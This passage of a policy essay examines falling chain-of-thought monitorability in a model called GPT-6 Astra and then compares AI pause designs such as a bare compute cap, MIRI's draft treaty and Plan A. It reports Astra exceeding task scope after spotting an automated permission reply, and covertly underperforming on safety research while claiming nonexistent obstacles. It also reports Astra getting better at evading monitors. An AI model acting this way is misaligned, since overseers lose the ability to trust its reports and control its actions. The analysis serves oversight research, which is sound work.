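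Investigators could still learn a good deal from Astra's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In the runs most likely to lead it outside its assigned task, Astra always considered in its chain of thought what was in scope, but often went beyond those limits anyway. In some runs it asked permission, received an automated reply, recognised in its reasoning that the reply was automated, and proceeded. Someone who saw only its actions could easily have concluded that it had misunderstood the rules.

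OpenAI released Astra despite the decline partly because it performed better on alignment tests. In a simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Korbak and colleagues had accepted that a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability. But that gain is harder to verify in a less monitorable model, because the monitor may miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI expects a model's actions alone to reveal most highly destructive behaviour, but not subtle failures such as deliberately poor work.

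OpenAI later found a failure of this subtler kind. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's report that, on tasks related to AI safety, Astra had abandoned working solutions and claimed to face obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

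To check the pattern, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Sol didn't show the same effect.

Marcus Williams, also quoted by thezvi, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought Astra might find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. Its chains of thought sometimes included brief ethical doubts, which fits this explanation. The monitors missed the problem, which researchers later found by noticing poor work and testing for it.

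### Control over written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is more trustworthy if the model can't easily change how it writes that reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* called this lack of control reassuring. In the accompanying study, models were given standard test questions with an extra instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word.

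Most models followed these instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. When the instructions applied to the final answer instead, the success rate was between 37.8% and 69.3%. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", wrote it, noted the mistake, and then wrote it four more times. GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's new model at the time, succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

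Six months later, OpenAI reported these results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Share that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 isn't directly comparable, because longer chains of thought are harder to control. But the three models in the table were given the same test and produced chains of thought of similar length, and Astra's advantage appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

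Astra was following an open request when it controlled its written reasoning, so that control doesn't amount to deception. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text. However, Astra was better than Sol at avoiding detection when researchers told it to, especially on tasks that needed little written reasoning. Monitoring remains a safeguard mainly on tasks that Astra can't do without writing its reasoning down.

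It is unclear why reinforcement learning increased control in Astra when it reduced models' control by more than a factor of ten in the March study. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes to the architecture didn't cause the difference. But it reports that control rose along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

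This reversal makes any forecast of readability uncertain. In March, it was reasonable to expect that more reinforcement learning would make chains of thought harder to manipulate. By September, the newest model's chains of thought were easier to manipulate, and the company that trained the model couldn't explain why.

### Thinking without writing

OpenAI also tested Astra with written reasoning switched off and found that it could do many more tasks than earlier models. Some questions required an immediate number, so Astra couldn't put its working in the answer instead. AISI's results suggested that the length of task Astra could handle without written reasoning had grown about tenfold. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer this setting to customers, but the ability also matters when a model can write out its reasoning and doesn't.

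In an independent test cited in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved 10% of a set of problems (odds of 1 to 9), for example, Astra would solve about 49% (odds of 8.6 to 9). The large difference suggests that Astra's decline in monitorability may not be typical of other companies' models.

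Astra's architecture may be part of the explanation. Shortly before the release, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping some of a transformer's layers (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*).

The news alarmed many safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the method.

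Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is modest compared with Huginn, the experimental model that stores only eight layers but runs through 132 for each token. By Pachocki's account, Astra can do somewhat more computation between words than GPT-4 could, but must still write down longer reasoning.

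The bigger problem for step 4 is that OpenAI adopted looping with no law limiting its compute. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but the controlled comparison by Schwethelm and colleagues found that looping usually wastes training compute. According to Understanding AI, looping saves memory, so the model costs less to run. Companies want cheaper models whether or not a government caps training.

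Developers may also have commercial reasons to hide reasoning. Kahn notes that hiding some of it makes distillation harder, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models. Kahn also describes Prefix Sliding, which saves compute by keeping the original request and the last few thousand tokens of reasoning but discarding much of what comes between. A developer could save the discarded text for a monitor, but wouldn't need it to run the model.

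### What companies disclose

Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them about architecture and training. Ajeya Cotra, who helped prepare METR's Frontier Risk Report, described the process in July 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence. METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether their models had architectures that let them think in "neuralese", and all four said no.

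OpenAI released Astra less than two months after Cotra's post. OpenAI's earlier answer may have been accurate, since it came before the release and people disagree about how much looping counts as neuralese. But a truthful answer about current models is weak evidence about the next one, and a critic who had used these answers to predict that reasoning would stay readable would soon have had to reconsider.

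Planned Obsolescence also describes how little METR could learn by questioning companies. Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misalignment, which ruled out open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the replies, and companies could remove information before publication. METR could therefore check for dangers it already suspected but had little chance of finding others.

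Many companies have said they intend not to put too much training pressure on chains of thought, but several have reported doing some by accident. If ordinary mistakes can expose the reasoning to this pressure, companies need to actively protect readability even when the architecture stays the same.

### What scaling does to readability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) used two indirect measures to study how training affects monitorability. These were models' ability to reason without a chain of thought and their control over what they write. The study found that reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase control, and that some architecture changes and lower perplexity after pretraining improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

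Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = e^L

L is the prediction error in the scaling law used earlier to define effective compute. If L is 2, perplexity is about 7.4, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If L falls to 1.9, perplexity falls to about 6.7. Developers lower L with larger training runs, better algorithms and better data.

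OpenAI forecasts, based on experiments, that its models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales toward more intelligent systems, though it calls its two measures imperfect. This contradicts the second half of step 4, because it implies that continued scaling without a cap would itself make reasoning less readable.

A cap would slow one source of this erosion. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and by the standard estimate better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together they raise effective compute about twelvefold. A developer already at the cap would have only the threefold gain, so it would need

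log 12 / log 3 ≈ 2.3 years

to make the progress that now takes one. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which a cap might prevent.

However, slower erosion doesn't necessarily mean that the first dangerous system will be more readable, because the cap would slow improvements in capability too. If reasoning without text depends mainly on how capable a model is, a model that took 2.3 years to build would be about as hard to monitor as an equally capable one that took one year. Society would still have longer to prepare.

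A cap could affect readability by changing which methods developers use. A developer under a cap might rely more on longer written reasoning, which helps monitors, or on looped layers, which probably don't. Developers without a cap choose between these methods too, and OpenAI has used both in Astra. A critic of a cap therefore has to show that scarce compute would push developers toward unreadable methods more than running costs already do.

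The evidence also weakens the critics' estimate of how much readability a cap would destroy. If developers would probably have given up readable reasoning without a cap, the added time in the invented break-even example has less harm to offset. Astra's results aren't enough to quantify that probability, but they make it hard to argue that ordinary scaling has a high chance of preserving today's level of readability.

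### Promises and possible repairs

Developers may still stop the decline. Korbak and colleagues urged developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a company could go back to an earlier version of the model. They also suggested that a company considering a less readable architecture should weigh the loss of monitorability and explain its decision when it releases the model.

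OpenAI has published more of these measurements than the paper could safely have assumed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, lists the fall in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch and calls preserving monitorability a core research goal. In the system card, OpenAI also promises not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training. The promise doesn't specify the limit, and it allows other methods to replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

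The decline has since continued in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. According to thezvi, monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions. Outsiders can't tell how close the new model came to the limit, because the limit hasn't been stated.

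Some researchers want firmer commitments. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on the 2025 paper. Understanding AI reports that the three had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring, and that Korbak believes he was fired for raising concerns about it. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and denies that their safety concerns were the reason. In an open letter, the three argued that companies shouldn't go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they still rely on it for safety.

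Competition makes it harder for one company to keep such a promise alone. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further with looping even if OpenAI didn't. Kokotajlo asked him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical rules. A shared rule would protect a company that pays more to run models with readable reasoning from losing customers to one that doesn't.

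Developers might also be able to restore readability through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which for a given question is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H is uncertainty. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer A or B, so the uncertainty is one bit. If its chain of thought always reveals which answer it will give, the uncertainty falls to zero and the chain of thought carries one bit of information. If the chain of thought would have been the same either way, it carries none.

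The reward doesn't need examples labelled as good or bad, or a monitor. A model trained to satisfy a particular monitor may learn to fool it. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested whose training had made their reasoning less monitorable. One had been trained to shorten its chain of thought, one against a monitor and one on artificial documents. In models without such damage, the method also made unsafe responses easier to predict, both from the text and from the models' internal activity.

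But a chain of thought can predict an answer without giving the real reason for it. In OpenAI's health test, Astra's text could have predicted its answer while leaving out the influence of the patient's opinion. A reward for predicting the output wouldn't necessarily correct that. Researchers had also prepared the three damaged models as test cases, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a model like Astra.

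If people can't rely on a model's written reasoning, they may be able to use its internals. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's activations, and it already uses such detectors in its own monitoring. Its system card also mentions "confessions" as a possible source of evidence. However, Understanding AI reports that interpretability research has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models. The same methods would be available under a cap, but if the cap counted all training, a repair stage like Bakker and Anwar's would compete with capability work for the same limited compute.

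## Pause designs that try to keep AI systems readable

A cap on training compute alone would leave developers free to replace readable reasoning with something more efficient. Two detailed proposals for slowing AI would restrict that choice. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban much of the research that could lead to a new kind of AI. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would let governments forbid unreadable methods and give developers extra compute to make up for losing them. The shift toward less readable AI that critics fear is therefore mainly a problem with a cap without such restrictions. But both proposals would require much more of governments, and nobody knows whether governments could detect a small, secret research project.

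| | Bare compute cap | MIRI draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fixed limit | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Grows inside inspected data centres |
| Research on algorithms | Free | Partial ban, which covers publishing and teaching | Public, with bans on unsafe methods |
| Unreadable methods | Legal | Illegal in medium-sized runs unless on an approved list | Governments can ban them |
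| Existing models | Stay in use | Stay in use, with little further training | Give way to stronger ones as a shared ceiling rises |

### The bare cap

Under a compute cap with no other rules, a company at the limit can use any method that gets more out of its compute, whether or not people can read the result. Some people would accept that risk to gain time. One participant in a forum discussion of Plan A favours heavily restricting the supply of chips without trying to stop algorithmic research, and guesses that in many circumstances this would lead to a delay of 15 to 30 years. The participant reasons that researchers who are short of chips also make slower progress on algorithms.

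A delay of 15 to 30 years would be much longer than the few years Carlsmith thinks a compute-based agreement could reliably deliver. It would also give researchers a long time to find a replacement for today's language models, and the design would not stop companies from adopting one.

### Thresholds in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a treaty to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The US and China would lead the treaty's coalition and would at first be the only members of its executive council.

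The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal without a special exemption |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Illegal without a special exemption |

The ban starts at about a third of the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that limit. The team set the limit this low partly to allow for better algorithms, and it describes all its numbers as best guesses.

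Several of the draft's definitions close loopholes in simpler caps. The draft counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play as training, so a developer couldn't escape the limit by moving compute out of pretraining. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's low-precision arithmetic would save time but wouldn't allow more operations under the cap.

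For a run in the middle band, the developer must hand over all the training code and data for inspection. Inspectors from the US and China must be at the site, and both must approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt work such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

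Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At their rated speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the main limit only very slowly.

The draft would keep language models readable mostly by preserving existing ones. Companies could keep running these models with as much written reasoning as they liked, but could train them further with only about 1% of the compute that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. That limit leaves little room for reinforcement learning to change how the models reason. It also leaves little room for the repair training that Bakker and Anwar propose, unless the technical body grants an exemption.

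The approved list could also keep latent reasoning out of new models. Huginn, a looped model, took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which would put it in the middle band, and inspectors could reject it if looping wasn't on the list. But Scher and colleagues describe the list as a way to catch signs of forbidden research, so the technical body would have to decide to use it to protect readability.

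The list doesn't apply below 10²² FLOP, where much of the research on unreadable systems takes place. The largest runs in Schwethelm's main comparison of looped and ordinary models used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Tiny Recursive Model, which solves puzzles without words, needed four H100s for about three days. Limits on training and chips alone would leave both experiments legal, so the draft also restricts research directly.

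### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think a long halt can't work without them. Their first reason is the steady improvement of algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls just as fast. A threshold of 16 H100s would shrink to a single H100 in

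log 16 / log 3 ≈ 2.5 years

and would later reach ordinary home computers, which the team doubts governments could monitor and thinks it would be wrong to monitor anyway.

Their second reason is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer alone gave a 7.2-fold improvement, or about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could come with little warning. Their third reason is that a different approach to AI might need far less compute than deep learning, in which case limits on training runs would not restrict it.

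*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop new kinds of AI that fall outside the ban's definitions. This is step 2 of the critics' argument. The team, which wants a halt, responds by making the ban wider.

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts training methods designed to avoid the thresholds or to work outside monitored facilities, along with better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning they monitor it, or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. The coalition could extend the restrictions to approaches outside machine learning, such as AI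 modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

Step 1 of the redirection argument therefore doesn't hold for this design, at least on paper. But the draft permits research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities. A network that solves only Sudokus and coloured grids might qualify, and the ideas behind it could later help someone build a more general system.

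The draft is also unclear about agents, the programs that Christiano hopes will keep AI readable. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models leaves out prompting, because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. But according to the accompanying notes, the prohibition would need to cover better algorithms for running models as well as training them. A strict reading could stop work on some of the most readable systems along with the least readable.

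### Looking for forbidden research

Governments can count chips, but an idea may exist only in someone's head or on a laptop, so the draft relies on watching people. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain what is illegal and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, monitor where they are employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

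The team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Tracking a large share of those people seems possible, and it would help detect an attempt to repeat what frontier companies do now. It would help less with an unfamiliar approach, whose inventor might never have worked at a frontier company. That person might be one of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or one of the millions with at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

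A treaty could offer incentives as well as threats by finding other work for AI researchers whose jobs it made illegal. That would leave fewer unemployed researchers, who some critics expect to join secret projects. Governments did this for former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994, when they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep them employed in peaceful work.

The draft also protects whistleblowers by cancelling confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offering them and their families asylum. With credible evidence of a violation, inspectors can demand access to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But every such inspection needs the agreement of the whole executive council, so at first the US or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

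If a country breaks the rules, the council can demand more monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. These measures work best against a data centre. A few people with ordinary computers offer no obvious target, and according to the draft's notes, a small group working on a different kind of AI would be harder to find than a large project.

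Carlsmith thinks a determined government could restrict algorithmic research fairly well inside its own borders, since governments already ban some research on dangerous pathogens and weapons. He is much less hopeful that one country could verify another's restrictions. Being highly confident that no secret project existed would require surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself" and much scarier than monitoring chips. He says this problem could be fatal to a pause lasting decades, though not to one lasting a few years.

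In reply to worries about authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse. If one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They propose narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries to limit abuse. This answers the claim that a treaty would concentrate power more than a race would, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would find a hidden project, which matters more for readability.

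Compute limits would make the search easier, but it would still be hard. Barnett found that about half of 36 important innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, and the draft leaves clusters up to twice that size unmonitored. A secret group could probably invent something new with that much compute. Training a powerful general model on the same hardware would be much harder, unless the invention enormously reduced the compute needed.

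### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes almost the opposite approach to research. It describes a future in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040 while AI continues to become more capable. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present this as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and expect superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, later criticised the reported looping in Astra.

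Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones, 98.5% of which Plan A estimates they could find. They move nearly all the chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, using monitoring technology that would take another year or two to develop. Developers may then train stronger models up to a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries stop at AI about as able as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment.

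In this design, most of the improvement comes from larger training runs, and governments try to slow progress in algorithms. The stated reason is that inspectors can guard a data centre but can't contain an idea once it is published. Developers are meant to favour improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of reinforcement-learning tasks or methods that work only at great scale.

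Plan A weakens step 2 of the redirection argument, because companies whose compute keeps growing have less need to economise on it. It also requires them to publish their research, so a company that discovered a new kind of AI couldn't keep the profits to itself. Alexander thinks once companies stop racing, they will have no reason to rush toward unreadable chains of thought. If some still want to, governments can ban the methods they would use.

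However, scaling and reinforcement learning can both make reasoning less readable even without a shortage of compute, and Plan A favours larger training runs and collections of reinforcement-learning tasks. Larger compute budgets would also allow bigger experiments, which researchers needed for some of their most important past discoveries. The capability limit and the bans on particular methods would have to counter all of these effects.

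Many readers doubt that governments would agree to the plan. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Other critics think China would never accept being permanently second and the US would never give up its lead. The MIRI draft also depends on agreement between the US and China, and both would get less in return than under this plan.

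### Using extra compute to pay for readability

A co-author of Plan A argues that a slowdown should be judged partly by how large a safety tax it lets developers accept. In a hypothetical example, a readable model needs four times as much training compute as an equally capable unreadable one. The table lists, for the best model of each kind, the compute an unreadable model would need to match its capability.

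| Rules | Best readable model | Best unreadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, any method | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, ban on unreadable methods | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| Allowance of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, any method | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Allowance of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ban on unreadable methods | 10²⁵ | Illegal |

Under the bare cap in the first row, a company that keeps its reasoning readable falls behind one that doesn't by a factor of four. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it needs

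log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26 years

or about 15 months of progress, to catch up. It can't buy its way out, because the cap forbids it from using the extra compute. In the last row it can, and the readable model becomes as capable as the unreadable one that the cap would have allowed.

But the third row shows that a larger allowance alone doesn't protect readability. A company could spend the extra compute on an unreadable model and keep its fourfold advantage. The ban removes that temptation, and it would also do so under a hard cap, as in the second row. Everyone would have somewhat weaker models under that cap, which many supporters of a pause would welcome. Extra compute mainly makes the ban easier for companies and governments to accept.

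A larger allowance also makes cheating more dangerous. Someone who secretly used the forbidden method with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would get a much stronger model than someone who did so with 10²⁵. The same is true if the agreement collapses and everyone goes back to racing with the data centres they have built. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this. The US would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its chips there, but each could destroy its own chips before the other seized them.

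Keeping reasoning readable may increase compute needs by far less than a factor of four. In Schwethelm's tests, most looped models needed more training compute than ordinary ones of equal performance, so a developer short of training compute would have chosen the ordinary, readable design anyway. Written reasoning takes more compute when companies run a model, and Plan A's extra chips could help with that too. Readability would add greatly to training compute only if someone found a much more efficient unreadable method, which is what critics of a cap worry about.

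### A co-author's odds

The same co-author has published rough personal estimates of the chance of a great future under three policies:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and goes well | 95% |
| Ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The co-author, who worries about latent reasoning and prefers a different design, still thinks the crude cap is 30 percentage points better than doing nothing. This counts against the critics' conclusion in step 5, but it also gives them some support, because the co-author thinks good design would add another 45 points.

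Readability accounts for an unknown part of those 45 points. In the crude version, governments can't tell safety research from capabilities research, so they restrict both, and researchers get less help from advanced AI. The co-author also worries that researchers would study the wrong systems. A long pause before the invention of the transformer, for example, might have produced safety research that was mostly useless afterwards. So the co-author thinks five well-used years could reduce the risk more than ten badly used ones.

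These are one person's guesses, and they come from an author of the plan that scores highest. They also assume slowdowns that last ten years. Another of the plan's authors puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within that time at about 50%, which works out at nearly 7% a year if the risk is constant. Suppose the crude cap fails half the time, and that failure leaves the world no better off than if nobody had slowed down. The chance of a great future is then

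0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%

Even if every failure ruined the future completely, the result would be 25%, still slightly above 20%. This calculation crudely mixes two people's guesses, but it shows how bad a failed cap would have to be to reverse the ranking. The co-author warns that a slowdown could do net harm if it came too early or governments ran it badly, but still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

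### Publishing research or restricting it

Plan A would make nearly all AI research public so that outsiders could see what each company was building. Many of its critics consider this its strangest feature. When METR asked companies whether their models used latent reasoning, it had to rely on their answers. Under Plan A, researchers anywhere could check by reading the training code. Regulators in different countries could also compare findings without trusting a single international agency.

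The drawback is that a secret project could read the same code. A co-author compares three ways of handling research, assuming that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute:

| Approach | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms, but protect model weights | 38% | 90% |
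| Let isolated auditors see everything and report on safety | 24% | 40% |
| Keep almost everything secret | 7% | 0% |

On these guesses, publication would reveal more than twice as much about safety as the isolated auditors would, but give secret projects about 1.6 times as much help. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a secret project could do with the extra help. The authors think a well-run project might divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The co-author puts the chance of such a project overtaking the agreement at about 20%, well below the 50% chance that the agreement breaks down.

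One critic argues in a forum discussion that this misses the main danger, which is that researchers who can share ideas freely might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres would then achieve little. The critic quotes Byrnes, who expects that once a new paradigm is known, tens of thousands of people or groups will be able to train such a system from scratch. Plan A concedes that a new paradigm would go straight to any covert projects and that nobody could undo this.

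Defenders of these designs reply that such a discovery is unlikely. Sudden improvements that work with far less compute than frontier models have been rare, and people have long tried and failed to build brain-like AI. One defender adds that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make most published ideas less useful to a project with few chips. That figure fits the evidence on transformers, but it comes from small experiments and a forecast based on them. It also describes past discoveries, while critics worry about a future one that might be different.

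The critic wants penalties for spreading advanced AI research and security clearances for the researchers. Chinese officials and scientists would work in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Governments have long kept military radar and nuclear research secret in similar ways. The critic also rejects the claim that publication removes the incentive to look for new paradigms, since researchers gave away many of the most important ideas in AI. For example, Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

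Another participant pointed out a weakness in the critic's own plan. If both governments knew how to build superintelligence with very little compute, either could do it secretly, which would make an agreement between them hard to sustain. The critic agreed that this would still probably end in disaster but thought secrecy would at least delay it.

Carlsmith describes a related problem for any plan that lets AI development continue. Before approving a new model, an international body might need to study the developer's methods. The US and China would then each expect their secrets to reach the other, and fear that the other was using them in a hidden project. Plan A avoids the leak by having no secrets about algorithms, but the leading country would have to give away its lead. The MIRI draft avoids most of the problem by stopping frontier development, though developers still have to show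 inspectors their code for medium-sized runs.

### The cost to free inquiry

One of Plan A's authors replied to the critic that limits on speech, including publishing, would probably also damage public understanding of AI risks and of companies' arguments that their systems are safe. The author was still open to stricter rules if governments became willing to adopt them and someone found a way to limit the harm.

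The MIRI draft would ban teaching and publishing some research, and it cites nuclear law as a precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a law violates free speech. An American ban on publishing AI algorithms could face the same free speech challenge.

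Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some of the most dangerous experiments. Voluntary restraint would be harder to achieve in AI research, because that field was small and new, while AI research is far larger and companies earn a great deal of money from its results.

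A rule that kept a new AI design secret would slow its spread but also leave fewer people trying to understand it, which could make readability worse. If someone invented an efficient but unreadable kind of AI, people would need to learn how to interpret it. Researchers outside the big companies did much of the work on Mamba, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Sokoban network, and they could do it because the designs were public.

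### Writing a ban on unreadable reasoning

Both designs could outlaw latent reasoning, but someone would have to define it. A ban on all reasoning in internal vectors would outlaw every language model, because even an ordinary transformer computes in vectors before it writes each word. A ban on looping would apply to both Huginn and Astra, although OpenAI says it limited Astra's looping. Lawmakers could instead limit how many steps a model may compute between written words. They could start from a proposed measure called opaque serial depth.

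A limit like that would still miss some of what went wrong with Astra. The model's monitorability fell mostly because it wrote less, and it described some workarounds in harmless-sounding terms. A model with an ordinary architecture could do both. Governments would also need to test finished models and refuse approval when the score is too low. For instance, they could check how often a monitor that reads the chain of thought can tell cheating from honest work. Inspectors could demand such tests under the MIRI draft for the medium-sized runs it allows, and regulators could make them a condition for raising the capability limit under Plan A. Developers would then have a reason to train for the tests, so regulators would have to keep changing them.
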